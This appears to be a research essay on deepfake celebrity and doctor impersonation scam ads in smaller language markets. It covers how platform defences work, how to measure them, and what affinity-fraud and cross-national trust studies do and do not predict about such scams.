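# Local trust and synthetic impersonation fraud: do global defences protect smaller language markets?

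## Synthetic impersonation scams and the defences against them

Synthetic impersonation fraud uses AI-made or AI-altered video, images or audio of a real person who did not consent. On social media it is usually an advertisement or post in which a doctor, newsreader or singer appears to recommend a cure or an investment. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls scam content that uses a public figure's image to draw people in "celeb-bait". Before generative AI, a stolen photograph and an invented quotation were enough for this kind of scam, and they often still are. Scammers can now also generate video of the person speaking any script they write.

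Synthetic impersonation scams can make a lot of money. *Takedown of criminal group selling fake medicines and supplements* (2026), from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, describes a network that authorities from 15 countries acted against in May 2026. Since 2019 the network had sold more than 400 differently named supplements, often using the names and images of famous people, and investigators suspect it of turning over at least €240 million. Eurojust does not mention AI, but the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Ads Fuel Massive International Dietary Supplement Scam* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the network advertised with deepfakes, which are synthetic videos that show real people saying or doing things they never did.

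BNR's *International fraud ring sold supplements as miracle cures* (2026) reports that the Bulgarian side of the case began with a tip-off from Miroslav Nenkov, a former acting health minister, who said that misleading ads were using his name and image. Many Bulgarians know Nenkov, but hardly anyone in Portugal does. This is an example of localized trust, which is strong in one country, region or language community and weak or absent outside it.

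Smaller markets are a concern because a platform like Facebook builds most of its defences once for the whole world, while a scammer can impersonate a different person in each country. A smaller language market is the audience for a language with few speakers or little advertising revenue compared with English. A language can be small by one measure and not the other (Danish has few speakers but wealthy advertisers, and Bengali is roughly the reverse), so anyone comparing markets has to specify which measure they are using.

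### One scam from start to finish

On 20 June 2025 a Facebook page called Great Wall Golf Club posted what looked like a segment of *Tarča*, a programme on Slovenian public television. In the video, the host, Erika Žnidaršič, introduces the actor Boris Cavazza, who says an arthritis cream developed by Dr Erik Brecelj ended his back pain. The video has Cavazza fighting pharmacists who tried to ban the cream, and then Brecelj appears to discuss the ban. Brecelj is a real surgeon, but he is known for cancer operations.

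Primožič (2025), in *Fake Video Misuses Identity and Image of Actor Boris Cavazza*, traced the footage for the Slovenian fact-checking site Razkrinkavanje.si and found that all of it came from public sources. The clip of Brecelj came from a government podcast about the health system, published two weeks before the fake. The host's came from an April episode on violence among young people, and Cavazza's from a 2019 video of life advice for children. Footage presented as a courtroom brawl between Cavazza and the pharmacists showed a fight in the Georgian parliament.

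The scammer then uses software that learns the person's voice from the clips and speaks a new script in it. A second step reshapes the mouth to match the words. The results in the Slovenian video were uneven. Mladen Borovič, a lecturer at the University of Maribor, called the Cavazza part "a very convincing deepfake" and thought its makers had used the many public recordings of the actor. Brecelj's part began with the lips and speech out of sync, then switched to a blurry screen.

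Scammers can use the same script in different countries. Reset Tech's *Clickbait Cures* (2026), a policy nonprofit's study of 350,549 Facebook ads for 390 health products, found the slogan "Why are the pharmacies silent?" in at least 3,000 ads, across all the EU's official languages. The Slovenian quarrel with the pharmacists has the same plot. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Spotlight Review #15* summarises an investigation by the Austrian broadcaster ORF, whose reporters began with a deepfake of one of their own newsreaders and found a network running ads around Europe, each version with a trusted regional presenter and a national "doctor".

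The video then has to reach people. About 22,000 people saw the golf club's post, and it is not clear that anyone paid to spread it. In the wider trade, scammers buy an audience through burner pages, which exist only to run ads. Reset Tech counted 22,320 advertising pages. One batch of 3,312, probably created by a script, had names such as "Ectogenic Pedaliaceae", landscape photographs, and a few harmless posts to make them look active before the first ad ran. Some advertisers also hide the product behind as many as nine harmless pictures of furniture or food in the same ad, hoping that a check won't get that far.

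A viewer who clicks usually lands first on a page made to look like a news article, which marketers call a pre-lander. DFRAC's *Clickbait, Clones, and Crypto*, an investigation of cloned news sites, found the same man's photograph used for the "news editor" on multiple sites, under different names in different languages. The sales page comes next. In a Philippine case described in VERA Files' *Ortho doc used in fake ad for joint pain cure*, a surgeon's altered interview led to a sales page with her hospital's name in its web address. Some sellers take payment immediately. The network in the Eurojust case had victims fill in a form, and a call-centre operator posing as a doctor rang them back to sell a supplement that did nothing. Some victims stopped taking the medicine their own doctors had prescribed.

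Finally, the seller drops the web address. When Primožič published, less than three weeks after the post went up, the post's link to the shop was already broken. Operators plan for this. Reset Tech saw them rotate domains and route visitors through several before the sales page, and Chen, in *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled*, found that three shops using one Taiwanese eye doctor's name had each registered their domain for one year. If a product drew too many complaints, the network in the Eurojust case renamed it and started again.

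### Where a defence could stop it

The earliest chance to defend against these scams comes when software generates the fake. Provenance is information attached to or embedded in a file that records who made it and how it was altered. A video generator can add this information to a clip, and a platform that reads it can warn the viewer. This works only if the scammer's tool adds the information and nothing removes it before the clip reaches the platform.

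Advertiser checks take place when someone opens an account to buy ads. The platform asks who is paying and can refuse a burner page before seeing any of its videos, regardless of whose face they show. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists advertiser verification among the measures Meta should adopt, though Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

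Once the advertiser submits the ad, face matching can check whose face it shows. According to Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams*, this happens only if automated review suspects that the ad is a scam using an at-risk public figure. Software then compares the face with that figure's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures, and Meta blocks the ad if the faces match and the ad is a scam. Face matching depends on enrolment, which means adding a person's face or voice to the list against which a platform checks content. In September 2025, Meta put the number of protected figures at nearly 500,000.

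Synthetic-media detection works at the same moment and needs no list. It looks for traces of the generating software, such as unnatural sound or a badly drawn mouth. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit examined the Slovenian video for Primožič and reported that 83 per cent of its audio departed from natural human speech. But many honest advertisers now use synthetic voices too, so a platform still has to work out whether an ad that uses one is fraudulent.

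When every other defence has failed, a user can report the ad, and a human or automated reviewer can take it down. Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) describes how someone turned a conference talk by David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of public health in Liverpool, into a TikTok video about the menopause. The university reported the video, but TikTok found no violation. TikTok banned the account only after Full Fact contacted the company, about six weeks after a colleague first spotted the video. By then it had more than 365,000 views.

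### Measuring whether a defence works

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 ads, of which 100 are scams, and its filter flags 90 of the scams and 99 of the 9,900 honest ads. Recall, the share of fraudulent items that a defence catches, is 90 per cent. The false positive rate, the share of legitimate items that it flags, is 1 per cent. Even at these rates, more than half of the flagged ads (99 out of 189) are honest, because honest ads are so much more common. Each wrongly flagged ad comes from a paying customer, which gives the platform a reason to be cautious about blocking.

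Most detectors produce a score, and the platform picks the threshold above which it acts. A lower threshold catches more scams but also stops more honest ads. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often quote the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine items flagged. A lower EER is better. A platform has no particular reason to use that threshold, so a low EER in the laboratory doesn't guarantee high recall on real ads.

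### The hypothesis in four parts

"Smaller language markets are underprotected" is too vague to test as it stands. It becomes testable as four separate claims about an ad that borrows a locally famous face:

1. The local face is on no list. The platform has enrolled international film stars and not the surgeon in Ljubljana, so face matching has nothing to compare. Meta notifies the people it wants to protect, so an investigator can start by asking those whose faces turn up in scam ads whether they ever heard from the platform.
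2. The language is scarce in the detector's training data. A detector that has heard a great deal of English and very little Slovene may miss Slovene fakes, or flag genuine Slovene speech. The test is to run one detector, at one threshold, on comparable real and fake clips in both languages.
3. The file carries no usable label. Here one saves the ad as a viewer receives it and looks for provenance information.
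4. The reviewer does not know the person. Someone who has never seen Žnidaršič present *Tarča* has no reason to find it odd when she introduces a miracle cream. One can report similar fakes in several languages and compare the decisions.

This list omits advertiser checks because burner pages are much the same in any language, although a platform could check advertisers more strictly in some countries than in others.

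All four claims need a comparison to support them. If fakes in English also arrive without labels, the third claim is true of Slovenia but does not explain why Slovenia would be worse off. The fourth claim confuses language with fame. Taylor-Robinson speaks English and works in a large market, but a reviewer could hardly be expected to recognise him either. (TikTok attributed its failure to a moderation error.) A fair test would compare Slovenian newsreaders with British ones, and Slovenian surgeons with British ones. Comparing a Slovenian surgeon with a Hollywood actor would show a gap even if language made no difference.

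### Three meanings of "underprotected"

People who call a market underprotected may mean that its inhabitants see more scam ads per head, that the platform catches a smaller share of the scams aimed at them, or that scams stay up longer before removal. A market can do worse than others on one of these measures without doing worse on the rest, as some invented numbers show.

| Invented market | People | Scam ads submitted | Recall | Ads that get through | Per million people |
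|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 million | 5,000 | 80% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Small, popular with scammers | 2 million | 500 | 80% | 100 | 50 |
| Small, mostly ignored | 2 million | 50 | 40% | 30 | 15 |

The small market that scammers favour gets two and a half times as many scam ads per head as the large one, although its defences are equally good. Scammers may favour it because advertising there is cheap or the product sells well. In the small market that scammers mostly ignore, the defences catch half as large a share of scams, yet people still see fewer scams than anyone else. Someone who looked only at exposure would therefore send a better detector to the wrong market.

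Exposure is the easiest of the three to observe from outside, but it still has to be measured with care. Meta's ad library gives each ad's reach, the number of accounts that saw it. The ads in Reset Tech's collection had a total reach of 878 million in the EU. That is nearly twice the EU's population because the total counts a person once for every ad they saw.

Recall is much harder to calculate because it requires the total number of scams, including those the platform blocked before anybody saw them, which a public library of ads that ran doesn't include. Counting the ads that later disappeared is a poor substitute. By March 2026, 67 per cent of the ads in Reset Tech's collection had gone, but most of the missing ones carried only a notice that the ad was no longer available, and Reset Tech could not tell whether Facebook had acted against them or their budgets had run out. About 22 per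 cent of the collection carried notices that named a breach of the advertising rules by the ad or the page behind it.

Slow removal adds to exposure only while an ad is still reaching viewers. If a scammer spends the whole budget in one day, removing the ad on the third or thirtieth day protects no one from it. However, the page that placed the ad can go on to buy others unless it is disabled. Facebook had disabled 24 per cent of the 22,320 pages in Reset Tech's collection.

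## What affinity fraud research explains, and where it stops

Affinity fraud exploits trust within a group. The fraudster usually belongs to the group, pretends to belong, or has won over one of its leaders. The group may be a church, an immigrant community or a workforce, according to *Affinity Fraud*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers have studied it mainly through Ponzi schemes, in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money and describes the payments as profit.

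This research is relevant to synthetic impersonation because both kinds of fraud associate a trusted person with a bad offer. But a Ponzi scheme that runs for years works differently from an ad for arthritis cream, and several findings about the first don't apply to the second.

### How affinity fraud works

A newcomer to a church might offer the congregation a fund that pays 2 per cent a month. People would ask a stranger who audits and regulates the fund, but they ask a fellow member less because they treat membership as evidence of good character. Christopher Yenkey, who studies organisations, told Chicago Booth, the business school where he then taught, that people ask "fewer questions ahead of time" within their own networks and monitor less afterwards.

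The newcomer then needs the support of someone the group respects. According to the SEC's *Investor Alert*, fraudsters commonly enlist the group's leaders to promote the investment, and those leaders may not realise it is a scam. A pastor who has put his own savings into the fund is persuasive because he believes in it.

The first investors in a Ponzi scheme receive their 2 per cent return on time and sincerely tell their friends about it, with bank statements to show. *Ponzi schemes and the roles of trust creation and maintenance* (Carey and Webb, 2017) describes this as trust that the schemer has to maintain through repeated dealings with each investor over a long period.

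When the payments stop, victims are slow to tell the authorities. The New Mexico Regulation and Licensing Department (2026) attributes this to embarrassment and a reluctance to turn in "one of their own". Many victims first try to recover the money within the group, which gives the operator more time to recruit.

### Do people check less within their own group?

*Tribes and Distrust* (Yenkey, 2015) examines a fraud in which corrupt brokers could choose which clients to steal from. Between late 2006 and early 2008, agents at Nyaga, then Kenya's largest stockbroker, stole cash and shares from about a quarter of its 100,000 clients. About 60 per cent of the clients belonged to the same ethnic group as the firm's owners. Yenkey's research assistants worked out clients' ethnic groups from their surnames, and he identified the victims from claims to a national compensation fund.

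Chicago Booth reports that clients of dishonest brokers were almost 20 per cent more likely to lose money if they belonged to the broker's own ethnic group. The risk was higher still for these clients in districts hit by the ethnic violence that followed the 2007 election, where people had the most reason to want a broker from their own group.

Unlike most studies of fraud, this one covers people who escaped as well as victims. But Yenkey observed only the thefts and inferred that a lack of checking explained them. Another possible explanation is that the brokers expected clients from their own group to keep quiet. The 20 per cent figure could also be too low or too high, because victims were counted by their claims. If loyalty kept some victims from claiming, the true gap is wider. In another paper on the same fraud, Yenkey argues that victims from other groups blamed the brokers' whole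 ethnic group and then avoided institutions its members ran. If that made them less willing to file a claim, the true gap is narrower.

*Mechanisms of Affinity Fraud Victimization* (Dearden, Jasperson and Miller, 2024) reports a spring 2020 survey in which 1,030 Americans chose which of two men they would rather invest with. Andrew is a respected member of "your church" and a friend of your friends. He has no known qualifications, needs the money quickly, and promises between 50 and 300 per cent a year from trading software. Jim is a stockbroker with a finance degree whom you have never met, and he expects about 6 per cent a year. About 36 per cent of respondents chose Andrew.

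Religious respondents chose Andrew more often. Each extra point on the religiosity scale was associated with 4 per cent higher odds of choosing him, so across the scale's 21 points, the odds for the most devout were a little over twice those for the least devout. General trust, measured with a single question, did not predict the choice (p = 0.24 with demographic controls), although Dearden and colleagues write in their abstract that it did "to a lesser extent". Older respondents were less likely to choose Andrew, which does not fit the view that age makes people more vulnerable to this kind of offer.

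Andrew and Jim differ in much more than church membership, so survey respondents who picked Andrew may simply have wanted the 300 per cent. To isolate the effect of a shared church, one would describe Andrew as a fellow member to a random half of the respondents and omit that detail for the rest. Dearden and colleagues report no such variation, so their result shows that religious people favoured this package, but not which part of it attracted them.

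### How Wincapita spread

Wincapita was a Finnish "investment club" that claimed to profit first from betting on horses and later from trading currencies. It ran from 2003 until March 2008, when its founder, Hannu Kailajärvi, took down the website and fled. By then it had more than 10,000 members, about 0.2 per cent of Finland's population. In *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?*, Rantala (2016) reconstructed its growth from 53,000 pages of police files.

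The files are unusually informative because nobody could join without an invitation from a member, or "sponsor", who knew them personally. The club's rules banned members from writing about it on websites or in mass emails. Police asked each investor who had sponsored them and whom they had sponsored, so Rantala could trace how the idea spread from person to person.

Only a quarter of the investors recruited anyone, and half of those who did brought in no more than two people. One sponsor brought in 120. Among sponsors with at least five recruits, the share with *k* recruits was roughly proportional to *k* to the power of −2.38. This implies that sponsors with 20 recruits are about a fifth as common as those with ten, so they are rare, but much more common than chance would produce. The busiest sponsors were typically men with high incomes, such as sales representatives and corporate managers,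 whose work or church put them in touch with many people every day.

Rantala tested how much these few people mattered by simulating networks with the same number of investors, the same share of sponsors and the same average number of recruits per sponsor, but spreading the recruits more evenly. Everyone in the real network was within 15 introductions of Kailajärvi, while the simulated networks needed 161 on average to reach as many people. Faster spread also brings in new money sooner. In a simple model of the scheme's cash flow, the real network could pay each member 12.5 per cent of their stake per round without running out of money, compared with 2.4 per cent for the average simulated network.

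Members also waited before they recruited. Investors had to leave their money in for six months, and the typical recruit joined seven months after their sponsor. By then most sponsors had made a profit on paper, and some had received cash. Rantala suggests that recruits replaced the hard question of whether to trust the scheme with the easier one of whether to trust the person telling them about it.

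Rantala (2017), in *Keeping Up with the Ponzis*, found that recruits also invested more when their sponsor was older, better educated or better paid than they were. Rantala compared people recruited by the same sponsor, so general differences in how persuasive sponsors were cannot explain the result. Having a better-paid sponsor was associated with an extra investment worth 6 to 12 per cent of the recruit's annual income.

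The same paper corrects a figure often given for the case. Advisor Perspectives' *Lessons from a Ponzi Scheme*, based on an interview with Rantala, puts the fraud at approximately €100 million. Members paid in more than €104 million, but the scheme had paid €89 million back out before it collapsed. Because some members had withdrawn more than they put in, the losers' combined loss was more than the €15 million difference, but still well below €100 million.

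### Why the schemes last, and whether trusting places have more of them

In September 2007 a Finnish television journalist suggested that Wincapita might be a Ponzi scheme. Many investors later told police that the programme had strengthened their faith. They saw no visible action from the authorities afterwards and assumed that somebody had checked the club and found it legitimate. About a quarter of the investors in Rantala's data joined after the start of 2008, in the scheme's last few weeks. Some investors still refused to accept that it was a fraud when police questioned them. Dearden and colleagues cite an American case in which, according to the prosecutor, a group of investors still believed that Andrew Kelley would repay their losses after he had confessed and pleaded guilty.

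Delay costs victims income as well as the money they have paid in. Vihriälä found in *Household Responses to Phantom Riches* that Ponzi investors' earnings from work began to fall when they joined, apparently because they thought they were getting rich, and fell again when the scheme collapsed. In the long run, they lost twice as much in income as they had lost directly on the investment.

If loyalty delays reporting, affinity schemes should last longer than others. *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 376 Ponzi and pyramid schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. Most were small, with medians of 150 investors and $14.7 million invested. The SEC's filings recorded family or friends among the victims in about 11 per cent of cases, a shared religion in 10 per cent and a shared ethnic background in 7 per cent.

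Schemes with an affinity link lasted longer, by about 20 per cent for each kind of link. Those advertised in the mass media ended about 40 per cent sooner, perhaps because regulators can see the advertising too. Affinity had no statistically significant effect on the money raised or on the operator's share of it. Only paying people to recruit, by commission or referral reward, was clearly associated with raising more money. Deason and colleagues present affinity schemes as more successful in general, and their abstract defines success as duration, money raised or the operator's cut, but their regressions support the claim only for duration.

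Deason and colleagues also report that Ponzi schemes are more common in states whose residents are more trusting. They measured generalized trust (trust in most people, including strangers) using survey questions about whether most people can be trusted and try to be fair. In the main model, the link between trust and the number of schemes is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). It is significant at the 5 per cent level in one of four variants, each of which adds a measure of local investment opportunities or the number of journalists.

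In the main model, states with an SEC office also had more than four times as many cases as otherwise similar states. Fraudsters may prefer financial centres, but the SEC may also find more fraud near its offices, in which case the count partly measures where the SEC looks. States with more religious adherents had fewer schemes once the model allowed for population and the other factors. Deason and colleagues point to Utah, though, where many residents belong to the same church and the SEC prosecuted 5.6 schemes per million people, the highest rate of any state. Local officials have warned about affinity fraud for decades, and The Daily Universe's *Church and government officials warn against affinity fraud* reports several more large cases there in 2025.

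Even a strong correlation between trust and fraud across states would not show that trusting people become victims. The victims in a trusting state might be its wealthier residents, or its most suspicious ones, persuaded by a neighbour they trusted. Dearden and colleagues measured trust person by person and found no significant link. The survey questions also do not match the theory. Affinity fraud depends on particularized trust, which is trust only in people one knows or counts as one's own group. Someone who distrusts every stranger but believes everything said at church would give the least trusting answers in the survey, yet would be an ideal target.

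### Who is missing from the data

| Study | In the data | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deason and colleagues | 376 schemes that the SEC took to court | Schemes that nobody discovered, or that victims settled among themselves |
| Rantala | Members of one very successful scheme | People who declined an invitation, and schemes that never caught on |
| Yenkey | One broker's clients, robbed or not | Victims who never filed a claim |
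| Dearden and colleagues | Members of an online survey panel | Any real investment |

These gaps alone could produce some of the findings. If, for example, church members quietly settled half of the frauds that collapse within a year, and the SEC never heard of them, the affinity schemes that reached court would be mostly long-lived. Affinity schemes would then seem to last longer than others even if, on average, they don't. Deason and colleagues cannot rule this out, because the reluctance to report that might explain their result also determines which cases they see.

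Rantala can show that people joined Wincapita through friends, but the club was invitation-only, so they had no other way in. The police files do not record how many people heard the same pitch from a friend and said no. If nine out of ten refused, personal trust was not very persuasive, and the scheme grew because members approached so many people.

### What carries over to a synthetic face

Borrowed credibility carries over most easily to synthetic impersonation. *The optics of fraud*, a review, lists professional designations alongside religion and ethnicity as affiliations that make offenders believable. A scammer who puts Dr Brecelj's face on a cream takes on a surgeon's standing without joining any group. The lower level of checking plausibly carries over too, since a viewer who thinks the host of *Tarča* has already questioned the doctor has less reason to look up the seller.

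Part of this credibility comes from institutions, however. Deason and colleagues use the sociologist Lynne Zucker's division of trust into three kinds, based on institutions, past dealings or shared characteristics such as religion. They expected institutions to matter least in Ponzi schemes, which rely mostly on informal contact. The fake *Tarča* segment relied heavily on institutional trust, using a public broadcaster, a current-affairs programme and a medical title. The viewer and the presenter share a language and a country, a much looser bond than belonging to the same congregation.

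The personal contact found in affinity fraud does not carry over to the impersonation of a media figure. Someone who has watched Erika Žnidaršič for years may feel they know her, but she does not know them. Psychologists call this one-sided bond a parasocial relationship. A scammer can use this familiarity, but the viewer has no past dealings with her and no way to ask her a question and get an answer.

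The impersonated person also never vouches for the product. In the church, a cautious investor can ask the pastor, who will sincerely endorse the investment, so a little checking may even help the fraudster. In an impersonation scam, anyone who reached the real Žnidaršič would learn at once that the video was fake, so these scams depend on nobody asking him.

For the same reason, group loyalty should not protect these scammers for long. An impersonated doctor is also a victim and has good reason to go to the authorities, as Miroslav Nenkov did in Bulgaria. People who bought the cream may be embarrassed, but they can report the scam without turning in a friend. Duration is the only kind of success for which Deason and colleagues found an affinity effect, and it matters little to a shop that registers its domain for a year and takes a single payment from each customer.

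These frauds also start without recruitment by friends. Wincapita grew without advertising because its members did the selling, whereas the sellers in Reset Tech's collection had to buy advertising. Some of Rantala's results about sponsors may not transfer either. In *Keeping Up with the Ponzis*, recruits tended to invest more when their sponsor's income was higher relative to their own, and the effect was greatest when the sponsor earned only slightly more. The sponsor's absolute income made no significant difference. That looks more like keeping up with a neighbour than deferring to a rich man, and few viewers compare themselves with a television presenter. The effects of the sponsor's age and education fit better with credibility, which a surgeon would have.

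Trust may outlast the relationships that created it. Blois and Ryan (2013), in *Affinity fraud and trust within financial markets*, describe how a fraudster can start with a community's trust and use it to win business from organisations, where personal ties matter less. But they worked from published articles about known frauds, and in their account real relationships came first. Some impersonation scams start with an ad and add personal contact later, as the network in the Eurojust case did with its call-centre "doctors". Carey and Webb's account of trust built through repeated dealings may apply better to this later stage than to the ad, because the victim is now dealing with someone who answers questions.

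### Predictions for local faces

If impersonation fraud works through local trust, a face should sell better where people know it. The cleanest test would use two presenters of similar standing, say a Slovenian and a Portuguese one, who both agree to take part. Researchers would dub each presenter into the local language and show them to randomly chosen viewers in both countries, advertising the same invented product. If the affinity account is right, each presenter should sell more at home. If the Slovenian presenter sells more in both countries, looks or delivery would explain it. If the two sell equally well in both countries, a familiar face adds nothing that a competent actor could not, and the analogy with affinity fraud fails.

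The same experiment could measure checking. Researchers would give each viewer a link to the seller's company details and record who opened it before deciding whether to buy. If recognising the presenter makes people check less, viewers who recognise the presenter should open the link less often. If they buy more but check just as much, the face increases sales in some other way, perhaps by stopping people from scrolling past. Familiarity might also help viewers notice that a voice is wrong, which experiments on familiar faces and voices can address.

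Another test is how people respond to warnings. The journalist's suspicions about Wincapita did little to deter its members, because they had friends who were being paid. A viewer of a fake ad has no such friends, so a clear denial from the impersonated person should cut sales sharply among those who hear it. If they keep buying despite the denial, they must have some other source of loyalty to the product or the seller, and impersonation scams would be closer to affinity fraud than the one-sided relationship suggests.

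Investigators who seize a seller's order book could look at the pattern of purchases. Sales that rise and fall with the advertising budget and are scattered among unconnected people would fit a scam that sells to an audience. Sales that continue after the ads stop and cluster in the same families or workplaces would mean that customers had begun to recruit each other.

Scammers may favour a regional newsreader because viewers trust her, or because Meta's face matching protects film stars but not her. Both explanations predict many local faces in scam ads, so counting those faces does not show which is right. But if local faces were already common before Meta introduced face matching, or are common now on platforms without it, evasion cannot be the whole explanation.

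## What cross-country trust studies predict

Trust surveys cover far more countries than fraud studies do, so they are a natural place to look for predictions about whose likeness scammers can use to sell a fake cure in each country. But the surveys measure trust in strangers, professions and news brands, while a scam ad relies on trust in one particular person, which may not follow the same pattern.

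### Who counts as "most people"

Most comparisons between countries rely on a question that the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann wrote in 1948. It asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful. The World Values Survey, a long-running study of attitudes in many countries, adopted it in 1981, and it has since become the standard measure of trust, according to Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*

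The share of people who say that most people can be trusted varies widely between countries. When Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, 83 per cent of Swedes said so, compared with 55 per cent of Americans and 14 per cent of Turks. Turkey was also near the bottom of a 30-country Ipsos poll, *30% of adults say most people can be trusted*, but the highest scores in that poll were in China and India, at 56 per cent each.

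Researchers use the question to measure generalized trust, which extends to strangers. But respondents decide for themselves who "most people" are. One may picture a crowd in a foreign city, while another pictures the people on her street. If the second answers yes, she may be expressing trust only in people she knows.

Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, worked out which group respondents had in mind when asked about trust in "most people". They used new World Values Survey questions that asked separately about trust in an in-group, such as family and neighbours, and an out-group, such as foreigners and people met for the first time. For each of 51 countries, they estimated how closely answers to the standard question followed trust in each group.

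Suppose half the people in each of two countries say most people can be trusted. In the first country, those who say yes are mostly people who also trust foreigners, and trust in neighbours makes no difference to the answer, so "most people" there must include strangers. In the second country, those who say yes are the people who trust their neighbours, and trust in foreigners makes no difference. The two countries have the same level of trust but a different radius of trust, which is how wide a circle of people respondents have in mind. A radius-adjusted score ranks the first country higher.

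In 41 of the 51 countries, "most people" referred mainly to out-groups, so the standard question works fairly well in most places. The radius was wider in wealthy countries and much narrower in Confucian ones. Adjusting for radius lowers China's ranking most visibly. China usually comes near the top on the standard question, as it did in the Ipsos poll, but Welzel told The Local's *Survey* (2011) that only South Koreans and Thais had a narrower radius than the Chinese, who trusted familiar people and not strangers. Sweden, Switzerland and Norway lead the adjusted ranking, and Turkey, Rwanda and Trinidad and Tobago come last. *Individualist–Collectivist Culture and Trust Radius* (2015), a later study of 36 countries, also found a wider radius in individualist cultures than in collectivist ones.

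Lin and Gelfand argue that the problem goes beyond wording, because researchers have built their measures around the kind of trust common in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. People elsewhere may rely on long-standing mutual commitments instead, and so appear distrustful in surveys about strangers. Across five datasets, three from surveys and two from economic games, Lin and Gelfand report that generalized trust is higher in countries culturally closer to the United States. This correlation does not prove that the measures are biased, because they also link trust to effective courts and low corruption, which may make strangers safer to deal with.

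A country with high generalized trust (in strangers) can also have high particularized trust (in people one knows). In King's College London's 24-country comparison, *UK public among most trusting in world*, Britain ranked second for trust in foreigners and joint first for trust in people one knows personally. A scammer who relies on viewers' trust in a familiar person could therefore find plenty of it in Britain as well as in China.

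The radius of trust does not show whether people treat a newsreader, whom they know only through a parasocial relationship, as familiar or as a stranger. An impersonation of a local newsreader should work very well on South Koreans and Thais if they count her among the familiar people they trust, but badly if they see her as a stranger.

### Trust in doctors and scientists

The evidence on clinicians is more direct. The polling company Ipsos (2026) asked people in 31 countries about 22 professions. On average, 58 per cent called doctors trustworthy, more than for any other group, followed by scientists at 57 per cent and teachers at 53 per cent. Those three professions filled the top three places in all but four countries. An earlier edition gave much the same result. Trindade Pereira (2025) examined its 11 EU countries for Euronews and found doctors and scientists ahead there too. Hungary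 and Romania were among the 11, so the pattern is not limited to large or rich markets.

In the 2026 survey, 15 per cent of respondents trusted advertising executives and 14 per cent trusted social media influencers. A seller who puts a surgeon in an ad replaces a messenger few people trust with one most people trust.

However, the ranking varies less between countries than the level of trust. In France, 70 per cent of people trust doctors, according to Ipsos' *Médecins, politiques, IA* (2026), so some other countries must be well under the 58 per cent average. Impersonating a doctor may therefore be the most effective option for fraudsters almost everywhere, but still work much better in France than in other countries.

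The largest recent survey, the Wellcome Global Monitor, measured trust in science and scientists, not doctors. It is run by a British health research charity and involved interviews with more than 140,000 people in 140 countries in 2025. CIDRAP's *Trust in science 'under pressure,' global survey finds* reports that 32 per cent trusted scientists "a lot", down from 43 per cent in 2020. Trust in science was highest in North America and Europe and lowest in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia.

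Trust in science varied widely with wealth and confidence in health care. According to Gavi's *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind*, 20 per cent of people in financial difficulty trusted science a lot, compared with 39 per cent of people who were comfortably off. Among people with a lot of confidence in their country's hospitals and clinics, the share was 43 per cent. A lab coat should therefore impress some viewers much more than others within the same country.

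Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, also found that trust varied within countries, with some of the variation connected with political orientation, but found no widespread lack of trust. Their 71,922 respondents mostly trusted scientists, and a majority wanted scientists to play a larger part in policymaking, according to the University of Bath's *New global research reveals strong public trust in science*. People who want this are unlikely to find it odd when a scientist appears on camera to advise the public.

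These surveys all cover professions as a whole, and people can feel differently about individual members. Edelman (2026), a public relations firm that surveys 16 countries about health, reports among its findings from the past five years that people trust their own health providers but not leaders. A hospital's head of surgery fits both categories, because her patients see her as their own doctor and everyone else sees her as a senior official with medical training.

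The choice of defence depends on whether viewers trust doctors in general or a particular doctor. If they trust anyone who looks like a doctor, a scammer can invent one, and face matching will fail in every market because there is no real person to enrol. If they respond to Dr Brecelj because they have heard of him, enrolling him would remove a likeness that the scammer cannot easily replace.

### Trust in newsreaders and news brands

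People trust newsreaders much less than they trust doctors. In a 32-country survey by Ipsos (2024), 30 per cent of respondents called television newsreaders trustworthy and 32 per cent untrustworthy. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found that trust in news generally had fallen to its lowest level since measurement began in 2015. The steepest drop was in the Philippines, where the share who trust most news most of the time fell from 38 to 28 per cent in a year (Chua, 2026, *Filipino trust in news posts biggest fall*).

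People can distrust "the news" in general and still believe the programme they watch, so impersonating a newsreader could work despite these figures. The University of Oxford (2026), where the Reuters Institute is based, says in its summary of the same research that audiences still largely trust the news providers they know best.

In Singapore, The Online Citizen's *CNA named Singapore's most trusted and most-used online news brand* (2026) reports that four of the five most trusted brands belong to the state-owned broadcaster Mediacorp. CNA, the most trusted, also reaches 47 per cent of people online each week. A scammer there can use the face of a presenter who is widely known and works for a trusted brand.

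NewscastStudio's *Local news outperforms network brands' trust levels* (2026) reports US trust scores of 56 per cent for local television news and 53 per cent for local newspapers, higher than any national brand in the survey. The Reuters Institute asks people to rate only the brands they have heard of, so a brand can score well even if few people outside one region know it. Anyone who can target ads at a single city can reach the people who know its local presenters and avoid everyone else.

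A reviewer in another country may be as unfamiliar with a news anchor in Tulsa as with Erika Žnidaršič. Slovenia would be less protected than Tulsa only if the defences that don't depend on fame, such as speech detection, worked less well there.

Brand scores are still an indirect measure of trust in presenters. A presenter can be more or less popular than her channel. Someone who tells a pollster that newsreaders are untrustworthy may make an exception for the one he has watched for 20 years.

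### The right amount of trust

Political scientists usually treat trust in strangers as a good thing. *Three forms of trust and their association*, by Newton and Zmerli, notes that many writers consider it the more valuable kind of trust in a large, mobile society. But *The Right Amount of Trust*, by Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2016), found that people's incomes rise with their trust in others up to a point and then fall. An earlier version of the paper estimates that trusting much too little or much too much costs people about as much income as not going to college.

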